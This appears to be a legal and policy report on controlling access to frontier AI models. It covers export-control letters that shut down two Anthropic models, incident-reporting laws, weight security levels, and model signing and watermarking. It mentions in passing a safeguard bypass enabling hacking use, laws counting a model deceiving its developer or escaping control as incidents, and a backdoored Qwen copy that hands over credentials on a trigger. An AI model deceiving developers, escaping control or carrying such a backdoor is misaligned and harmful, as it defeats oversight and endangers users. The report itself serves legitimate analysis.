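An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government before releasing them. S&P Global (2026) reports that developers could do this up to 30 days before release, and that they and officials could together choose "trusted partners" for early access.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a few days later. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that limited its use for hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards, which could let users have the model find unknown security flaws and write working attacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White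 House.

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including to foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices. In a statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic also argued that the reported weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

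The letter did not ban American customers, but Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide that day. It left its other models running. Anthropic's regional limits depend on where a customer is and who owns it. Neither shows a user's citizenship, so the limits do little to distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one.

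Foreign governments noticed how quickly this had happened. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that relied on them would suffer. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* connects his warning to the growing appeal of Chinese models that a company can download and keep.

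On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It gave no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. Anthropic had always offered Mythos 5 to a limited group, so the government could check a short list of organisations. Nobody could make such a list for Fable 5, which was open to the public. For a few days, a Canadian engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos 5, while a Canadian designing a website could not use Fable 5.

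Commerce withdrew the restriction on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Some accounts say the whole directive was withdrawn, but S&P Global calls the change a partial reversal, and National Law Review reported later in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the government intervened, so it is unclear how much of that limit was a legal requirement and how much was the company's own policy. The government never published either letter in the Federal Register, the official journal for American regulations.

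In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the first letter before a House committee. He would not confirm or deny the report about Jassy, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order, which suggests that they are under some pressure to use the voluntary system.

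### Whether Commerce had the power

Three days after the shutdown, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The letter relied on two legal provisions, and neither fits it perfectly.

One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls and specifically mentions informing a person that they need a licence, which supports the use of a private letter. But the power applies to technologies the government has identified through a process involving several departments. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A challenger could use that testimony, unless Commerce can show that the departments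 had already identified this kind of AI model.

The other provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The fear that Chinese spies might use Mythos 5 is a reason to restrict access from China, but a poor reason to restrict a software developer in Toronto. A spy can easily pose as a Canadian online, as Commerce could reply, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold over the internet.

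Mayer Brown also question whether a model is "technology" at all. The Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, such as the plans for a jet engine. The letter did not name the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The definition in the EAR includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

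The most serious objection concerns access through an API. Congress defined an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. BIS has long advised, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud services fall outside its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took the same view of software. A company was exporting a program if it let foreigners download it, but not if it kept the program on an American server and let them use it from abroad, as long as they received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

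That describes a closed model well. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. In its letter, Commerce nevertheless treated API access as a controlled release. If BIS already had this power, it would hardly have needed the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed.

The condition about controlled technology gives Commerce a partial answer. Unlike a rented computer, which does only what the customer tells it to do, a model can supply knowledge the customer lacked. If Mythos 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign user, the provider would have sent that person more than computing power, so some answers could count as exports. This does not explain why a licence should be necessary for requests that involve no controlled technology, such as asking for a poem.

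BIS can change the position it took in the advisory opinions. But if someone challenged the new position in court, the judges would have to decide for themselves what Congress meant by "export". American courts have not deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024.

The restriction on Anthropic's staff had a firmer basis than the one on its customers. An engineer who works on a model may handle the weights, the training code and unpublished methods, and showing them to a foreign colleague is an ordinary deemed export if the material is controlled. But an accountant at Anthropic who only sends the model questions is in the same position as a customer.

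### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

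According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion asked the federal court in Washington, D.C., to set the directive aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Anthropic, which is not a party to the case, thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter, even though the two were already in court over the government's decision to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk.

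No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to be public. Legion faces several obstacles. The reform act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging government agencies. That exemption is one reason to argue, as Legion does, that Commerce exceeded its powers altogether. The government could also argue that Anthropic, not the letter, cut off Legion's American staff. That argument would not work for the Canadian programmers, whom the letter directly affected.

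The return of Fable 5 on 1 July is another problem because courts usually dismiss a case once the plaintiff has what it wanted. They can make an exception if the government might do the same thing again, and Kessler's testimony about BIS's tools would help Legion argue that it might. If the court dismisses the case for this reason, it will not settle whether API access is an export.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

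The rule that removed 4E091 in November 2026 also created a new control on remote access to chips, though not to models. American law already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in South-East Asia to serve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop people from using such arrangements to get round the existing restrictions. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

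The licence requirement is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It applies if a chip supplier knows that a data centre abroad gives more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 counts for 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as would 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A supplier must also ask how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use.

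The rule requires a licence for hardware and is not a general control on using models through an API. It does not apply to chips in American data centres, because those chips have not left the country, so it does not cover a request that a relay forwards from Mei, the programmer in Chengdu, to a server in California. It would not cover her even if she directly used a server in Frankfurt, because she is a person, not a company, and her coding would need far fewer than 758 chips.

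The rule does mention models, however. Holland & Knight quote its introduction, which extends the control to a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company", D:5 being BIS's name for the group of countries under an arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise says a licence is required when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies.

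Suppose Tembusu, an invented company in Singapore, rents 900 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and uses all of them to run a model for a bank in Shenzhen. Although Tembusu is not Chinese, it is using about 14.2 million TPP for a Chinese company. If the data centre's supplier knows this, the supplier needs a licence to send the chips. If the chips are already there, the data centre needs permission to start using them this way. The bank's employees don't need a licence to use the model.

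The meaning of "providing" a model is less clear. Tembusu might train a model and give the bank the weights, or keep the weights and answer the bank's requests. The rule's wording could cover both. The broader reading suits the rule's purpose, since the bank benefits from restricted chips either way. But if Tembusu's chips also serve hundreds of other customers, somebody has to decide how many chips to attribute to the bank. Morrison Foerster advise companies to raise the counting method with BIS during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

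Staying below the limit may not be enough. BIS also claims that an older control, from October 2023, has always applied to chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when the company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this view, a data centre with only 100 H100s would have needed a licence if one Chinese company rented 60 of them. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Many had understood the law differently, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

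According to Legal 500, the rule narrows BIS's older exemption for remote access but does not end it. Foreigners' ordinary use of hosted software is still generally not an export, so the rule does not retrospectively justify the letter to Anthropic. If BIS wanted a public rule for models like Mythos 5, Mayer Brown suggests it could use 0Y521, a temporary category for items the main list does not yet cover. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

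BIS has also used its export permissions to control who can use computers remotely. A January 2026 policy in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China on condition that the buyer screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A user who got past that screening could have the data centre's consent even though the US government had told the data centre to keep such users out.

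### Whether leaked weights are published

"Published" information is not subject to the EAR. Under section 734.7, technology or software is published when it has been made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on a website open to everyone. This is why anyone can send an ordinary open-weight model abroad without asking BIS for permission.

The Harvard Law Review essay presents section 734.7 as a plausible defence for Anthropic, but the defence fits Fable 5 poorly. The public could use the model but not obtain it, just as museum visitors can look at a painting without being given it. The defence would better suit a closed model whose weights someone has leaked.

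Suppose Petra's copy of the Brightwell model has been on Modelhall for a year, and thousands of people have downloaded it. Section 734.7 does not specify who must make the information available, so on a literal reading, leaked weights can count as published just as officially released weights can. This reading also makes practical sense, since BIS gains little by requiring Hannah to get a licence for a file that any foreign government can download.

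BIS could answer that Brightwell never lifted its restrictions on sharing the file, and that strangers did not remove them by ignoring them. It could also object that a thief should not be able to end export controls by posting what he stole. American judges had a similar worry when people posted trade secrets online, but the owner of a trade secret loses only its own property, while here the public might lose a protection.

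In 2015 the State Department, which controls weapons exports, proposed a rule under which military technical data would not enter the public domain if someone made it available without government authorisation. The department never adopted that provision. The draft shows that officials know how to require authorised publication when they want to, and section 734.7 contains no such requirement. This is weak evidence about what BIS's rules mean, but it helps the downloader a little.

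Neither BIS nor a court appears to have decided whether leaked weights are published. The literal reading seems better once the file is freely available to anyone. That reading would not help Owen, who gave the file to Petra privately, and the transfer could have been a deemed export if Petra were a French student in Seattle. The literal reading also would not excuse Petra's upload if the weights were controlled at the time, because putting a controlled file where foreigners can download it is itself an export.

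Whether a leak counts as publication can matter even when a developer shares its weights willingly, as Meta did with LLaMA. Meta barred approved researchers from passing the weights on, so its release did not publish them in the sense of section 734.7. If the torrent counted as publication, an anonymous leaker ended export controls on the weights that still applied after Meta's release.

The answer matters less now that 4E091 is gone, since most EAR99 exports need no licence. It still matters for someone who wants to send a leaked model to Iran, or whose customer works for Chinese military intelligence. Even if the weights are published, American citizens cannot freely help such a customer, because a separate rule restricts their support for foreign military intelligence whether or not the item is subject to the EAR.

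### China's rules at the buyer's end

The buyer's government can impose requirements too. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, the regulator has treated public chatbots as needing this approval and has published lists of approved services.

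The lists published up to 2025 contained Chinese models but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Foreign companies that wanted to offer AI features in China looked for local partners. Apple, for example, chose Alibaba for iPhones sold there.

A relay that sells Claude to the Chinese public is therefore likely to break Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's terms. The Taobao shop that sold Mei her credit offers the public an unregistered AI service. The shop could argue that a tool for programmers does not influence public opinion, but buyers can also use the same connection to get answers about politics or history. The relay is in Los Angeles, where the regulator cannot easily act against it, though the measures allow Chinese authorities to block foreign services that do not comply.

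Mei is in a better position than the shop because the registration duty falls on providers, not their customers. The measures also exempt organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public. Mei's employer would not have to register if it used Claude only to repair its own payment system, but it would become a provider if it built a public chatbot on the same relay. Other Chinese laws could still apply to Mei's use, especially if she sent customers' personal data abroad with her code.

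Registration may not cover a model that the provider secretly substitutes. If Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, as Anthropic alleges, Moonshot's approval for Kimi would be a poor defence, because the regulator assessed a different model.

If Anthropic opened its service to China and appointed the shop as an official reseller, Mei would have the developer's permission, and under BIS's older advice the sale might need no American licence. The shop would still have to register with the Chinese regulator before it could lawfully sell her access.

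## How AI safety laws and security standards count unauthorised access

The laws described so far mostly concern whether the person with access did something wrong. AI safety laws instead require the developer to protect its model and report certain incidents to a public authority. These laws often define unauthorised access much more narrowly than a developer's contract does, so a developer can suffer a serious leak and have no duty to report it.

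Two invented incidents illustrate this. Assume Brightwell earns more than $500 million a year and that each of its two largest models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It lets a hospital group run one of them on the group's own servers. Joan, a technician there whose job includes restarting and updating the model, copies the weights to a private drive and takes it home. Brightwell offers the other model only to selected organisations. Tomas, a contractor testing it, lets three friends use his login for two weeks, much as the Discord group used Mythos Preview. Neither incident hurts anyone, and Brightwell soon discovers both.

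### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

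All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. The first is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where its owner keeps it. The other three are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

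Brightwell therefore has nothing to report about Joan, even though she has a complete copy of its model in her house. If she sold the drive and the buyer used the model to hurt someone a year later, Brightwell would have to report that incident.

The first kind of incident covers only weights, so it doesn't apply to Tomas's friends. What they do through his login could still count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but the threshold is far higher. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. On the natural reading, a theft of weights is reportable if it injures one person,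 but a friend of Tomas's could use the model to help poison three people without triggering a report.

None of the laws defines "unauthorized", which matters in Joan's case. The hospital allowed her to handle the weights, so her access was arguably authorised. But nobody had permitted her to take a copy home, and "exfiltration" describes that well. If someone had been injured as a result, Brightwell would struggle to argue that theft by an insider does not count.

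The laws differ more in their reporting deadlines than in their definitions. California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, starting from reasonable belief, and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

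In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule works badly for stolen weights, because a theft that has not yet injured anyone is not a critical safety incident under the first definition. If a terrorist group stole a model and planned to use it the next day, a sensible developer would call the police, but the text does not clearly require it.

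The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was broader. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it counted unauthorised use of a model, and unauthorised disclosure of its weights, if the event increased the risk of critical harm. Tomas's friends were plainly unauthorised users, so Brightwell might have had to report their use without waiting for an injury. The old test was harder to apply, since a developer would have had to judge how much three people borrowing a login had increased the risk. But the state would have learned of a leak while there was still some chance of containing it.

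The laws do more about prevention. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". This duty covers Joan's case whether she counts as an insider or an outsider, and it applies even if nobody has been injured. It does not cover Tomas's case, because he transferred no weights. In Illinois, the duty takes effect in January 2028, as does a requirement for a yearly independent audit.

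The laws let each developer choose its own protections but require it to follow them. If Brightwell promises in its framework that customers cannot copy weights to removable drives, Joan's copy is evidence that Brightwell broke its promise. New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A vague framework is harder to violate, but New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase the California and Illinois laws do not use.

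Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a worried friend of Tomas's could tell the state what Brightwell had no duty to report.

### The European rules

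The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for the developers of such models, including reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure.

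Under Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, security should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. The recital lists access separately from theft, so the duty to protect a model seems to cover unauthorised use even when nobody takes the weights. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself.

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

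Under the code, serious breaches include the exfiltration of weights. Its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers, so a signatory cannot treat a theft of weights as too minor to report, even if it injures no one. Brightwell would have to report Joan's copy within five days under the code, but might never have to report it in California.

Brightwell's lawyers could object that the code defines exfiltration as access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor" or by the model itself, and that Joan had permission to work with the weights. But the code also tells developers to guard against disgruntled employees with access to sensitive resources, so it would be odd if an employee's theft did not count.

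The second argument is stronger. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines tie serious incidents to the events in Article 3(49) of the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Weight theft is not on the list, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A developer that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that a harmless leak is not a serious incident. A signatory would find that awkward to argue after agreeing to a deadline that explicitly covers weight exfiltration.

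Tomas's friends are a harder case because they took no weights and the code defines a "serious cybersecurity breach" only by example. Three people building websites with a borrowed login probably do not count as one. If the model could write working cyberattacks, as Mythos Preview could, a cautious developer might report the incident anyway.

Even without an incident report, Brightwell might have to update its Model Report because of the friends' access. Signatories give this report to the EU's AI Office. It explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if events materially undermine that explanation. The code's examples of such events include a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but did not. If Brightwell had justified releasing its model by saying that only vetted organisations could use it, access by three unvetted users would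 be a good reason to update the report.

| Law | Joan copies the weights | Tomas's friends use the model | Deadline for a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | No report unless someone is injured or killed | No report unless catastrophic harm follows | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | 72 hours |
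| EU, for signatories of the code | Report | Probably no report, but perhaps a revised Model Report | 5 days |
| EU, for other developers | Unsettled | Probably no report | "Without undue delay" |

The European rules could also leave a gap before a model is released. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines tie a developer's obligations to first making a model available in the EU and do not properly explain what applies during development. If someone stole Brightwell's weights a month before release, Brightwell could argue that the reporting duty had not yet begun. The American definition of a frontier model depends on the computing power used in training, not on whether the model has been released.

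### Who answers for a model after a leak

The American laws require the company that trained the model to report incidents. If Joan's copy ends up on a public website and a stranger uses it to injure someone, Brightwell must report the incident, because the model is still Brightwell's. Neither the hospital nor a cloud company that lost the weights while hosting them would have a duty to report. Brightwell therefore relies on its contracts to require customers and hosts to tell it about a breach quickly.

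A person who fine-tunes the leaked copy does not normally take over the duty. The California and New York laws apply to someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a hobbyist's fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. Brightwell may therefore have to report an incident involving a version it has never seen. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed this problem in her signing memo, which is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under the memo, a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified could state the limits of its knowledge. The reporting section of the amended Act omits this provision, though it lets a developer correct its report later.

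A developer that must report an incident is not necessarily liable for it. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may still argue that another person or factor caused the harm. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Brightwell would blame the stranger who committed the crime. That defence often works, but it is weaker if the crime is the kind of harm that better security was meant to prevent.

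The EU AI Act gives the main duties to a model's "provider", which it defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what happens when another company brings the model into the EU.

Suppose a Canadian company builds a medical chatbot on a Brightwell model and sells it in France. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, Brightwell is generally the model's provider, even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. But if Brightwell clearly excluded such use, the Canadian company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

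The same clause in Brightwell's contract then makes the Canadian company's access grey, because the permission does not cover France, and also moves Brightwell's regulatory duties to that company. The Canadian company would struggle to perform these duties, because it would have to document how someone else trained the model, and Brightwell has little reason to help a customer that broke its contract.

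A licence that only partly excludes the EU may not stop a developer from counting as the model's provider. If an American company sells a product in Spain that is built on Llama 4, Meta probably remains the provider, because its licence excludes companies based in the EU but not people who use products built on the model.

A company that modifies a model can also become a provider, though Orrick notes that this applies only to its modifications. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Cursor estimates that its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the original Kimi K2.5. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would be its provider in Europe, whatever permission it had from Moonshot.

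The guidelines do not clearly cover leaks. Hannah, who downloaded a leaked Brightwell model under a false MIT licence, might use it to sell translations in Germany. Brightwell never offered that model to anyone in Europe, so it can argue that it excluded the EU market as firmly as any developer could. On that view, Hannah becomes the provider, just as the Canadian company does.

Hannah could answer that she developed nothing, and that an exclusion should count only if the customer could have known about it. Her page named neither Brightwell nor any restriction. Treating her as the provider would also make her responsible for testing and documenting a model when she doesn't know who made it. Brightwell knows enough to do this work but did not choose to put the model on the market. The question is unsettled, and the exclusion rules fit a company that knowingly ignored its contract much better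 than they fit Hannah.

### RAND's five security levels

The state laws require developers to describe how they protect weights but do not set a minimum level of protection. Many people in the field use a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The European code cites RAND's report as an example of the guidance developers should compare their security against.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, 6 national security officials and 2 specialists in insider threats. They divided attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then worked out what a company would need to do to have a good chance of stopping each group.

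| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Approximate scale of one attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
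| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The figures describe outside attackers. An insider like Joan needs almost no budget, because she already has what an outsider would spend months trying to get. RAND puts insiders at level 3, so a company at level 2 may have little defence against its own technician, even if it is well protected against a lone hacker.

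The European code borrows from this scale. It describes "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, a description that almost exactly matches RAND's third group. It defines insider threats separately and includes accidental leaks among them.

Much of the protection against insiders comes from giving fewer people a readable copy of the weights. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require one. Joan needed to restart the model and check that it answered, and she could have done both through an interface that did not let her open the file. The European code applies the same idea to unreleased weights. Under the code, developers should keep a register of every device that stores them, raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and review who has access at least every six months.

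The size of the file also makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. RAND estimated that frontier models took up terabytes of storage. If Brightwell's model is two terabytes and its servers can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to send it over the network. That limit would not have stopped Joan, because a fast portable drive connected directly to the server could copy the same file in little over half an hour. The hospital would have had to block the drive itself.

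RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies to apply to their own systems, but a developer can also lose weights through systems that other people run. The two leaks RAND cites, LLaMA and Miqu, seem to have happened this way. If a developer meets RAND's security level 4 but sends the weights to a hospital at level 1, the weights are only as secure as the hospital's systems. The developer could require the hospital by contract to meet a higher level, but someone would have to check that it did.

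RAND also left the misuse of legitimate APIs outside its study. Tomas's friends never had access to the weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still have contractors sharing their logins. The European code's restrictions on account sharing are more relevant to Tomas, but they are part of its rules on access to company networks and would not obviously cover an account on a vendor's system.

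### How companies use the levels

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework follows RAND most closely. It matches RAND's security levels to what a model can do, recommending about level 2 for a model that could seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google argues that one company gains little by protecting its weights if its competitors do not.

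OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed its own security controls instead of adopting RAND's numbered security levels. This lets OpenAI fit its security to its own systems more freely, but makes it harder for outsiders to compare its security with Google's.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 introduced stricter security for its most capable models. Like RAND's level 3, this security was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it departed from RAND by excluding "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could ask for, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

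That exclusion was practical, because stopping trusted engineers from misusing systems they work on every day is expensive. But a technician in Joan's position at Anthropic could have fallen outside the standard, although RAND's level 3 covers her. A company can therefore claim security against the outsiders in RAND's third group without claiming to meet level 3, and a customer or regulator should ask whether such a claim also covers misuse by the company's own staff.

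## Finding out where a copy or an endpoint came from

Brightwell must be able to tell that a file on somebody's website is its own model before it can report a leak or sue over one. Hannah, who downloaded that file under a false MIT licence, needs to know whether the model is somebody else's. Both need provenance, which is evidence of where a copy of a model, or the model behind an API, came from. Classifying someone's access as authorised or grey also depends on how reliable that evidence is.

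Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can examine every number in it. An endpoint, the internet address where customers send requests, usually returns only text, and its operator can change the model behind it from one request to the next.

### Signatures on model files

A developer can sign a model before releasing it. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one weight, and signs the hash with the developer's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the developer's public key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, a valid signature shows that nobody tampered with the file on its way to the user. Sigstore, a common signing system, also ties each signature to the signer's online identity.

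If Hannah's file had carried Brightwell's signature, she could have learned who made the model. She still would not have known whether she was allowed to use it, because a leaked copy has the same valid signature as the copy Brightwell lent to the testing firm. Petra, who uploaded the file, could also have removed the signature or added her own, since a signature identifies who signed the file, not who trained the model.

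Few users check where their copy of a model came from. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to check those signatures manually when they download a model.

Fine-tuning or compressing a model also breaks its signature, even if the person who did it had permission. Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded, so the original developer's signature does not cover the file they use. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a usable model. None of those 198 included enough information about the software used to make the file for an outsider to repeat the process and check the result.

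That does not mean anyone had tampered with the files. For four collections whose publishers had disclosed the other inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out the two missing details: a compiler setting and the exact recipe for rounding each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore make many compressed models checkable by recording these details too.

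Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's signature before testing how it behaves. In guidance quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they warn, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The article describes a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which security researchers had hidden a backdoor. The copy handed over a project's credentials when a particular trigger was present, so a tester who never used the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

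### Watermarks that identify a customer

A developer that gives the same model to several customers can put a different hidden mark in each copy. Mistral said that the leaked Miqu model carried a watermark, but does not appear to have said whether it used the mark to identify the customer responsible.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe a way to identify which customer received a particular copy of a model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The method gives every customer a code with 16 positions, each with four possible symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol at each position, and adds the 16 that spell out a customer's code to that customer's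 copy. When the developer enters secret phrases, the copy sends them to particular experts, and the choice of experts reveals the code.

The method was up to 100% accurate when the researchers could inspect the weights, and at least 98.8% accurate when they could see only outputs. These are the inventors' own results, on five models with at most about 30 billion weights each, so they don't show how well the method would work on a frontier model.

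Fine-tuning or quantising a copy can change which experts respond. If the developer has the suspect file, it can then subtract its original weights from those in the file and calculate which of the 64 sets of changes remain. Two customers could also average their copies to blur both codes. Liu and colleagues designed the codes to resist this, but only up to a certain number of customers working together.

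A watermark identifies the customer who received a copy, but not who took it. If Brightwell had marked the hospital group's copy, the mark in Joan's file would lead to the hospital, not to Joan, the technician who took it home. The mark would be the same if a hacker had broken into the hospital. A copy stolen from Brightwell before the company added marks would have no mark.

The hospital could also point out that Brightwell holds all 64 sets of changes, so Brightwell itself could have made a copy with the hospital's code. Brightwell would have a good answer if it had recorded each copy's hash on the day it sent the copy, ideally with the customer's signature on the receipt.

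### Fingerprints and false matches

A fingerprint uses features that a model already has, so it works even if the developer never marked the model. Some fingerprints come from the model's weights and others from its answers. *SELF* (2025) proposes a weight-based fingerprint and warns that some earlier weight-based methods often match unrelated models.

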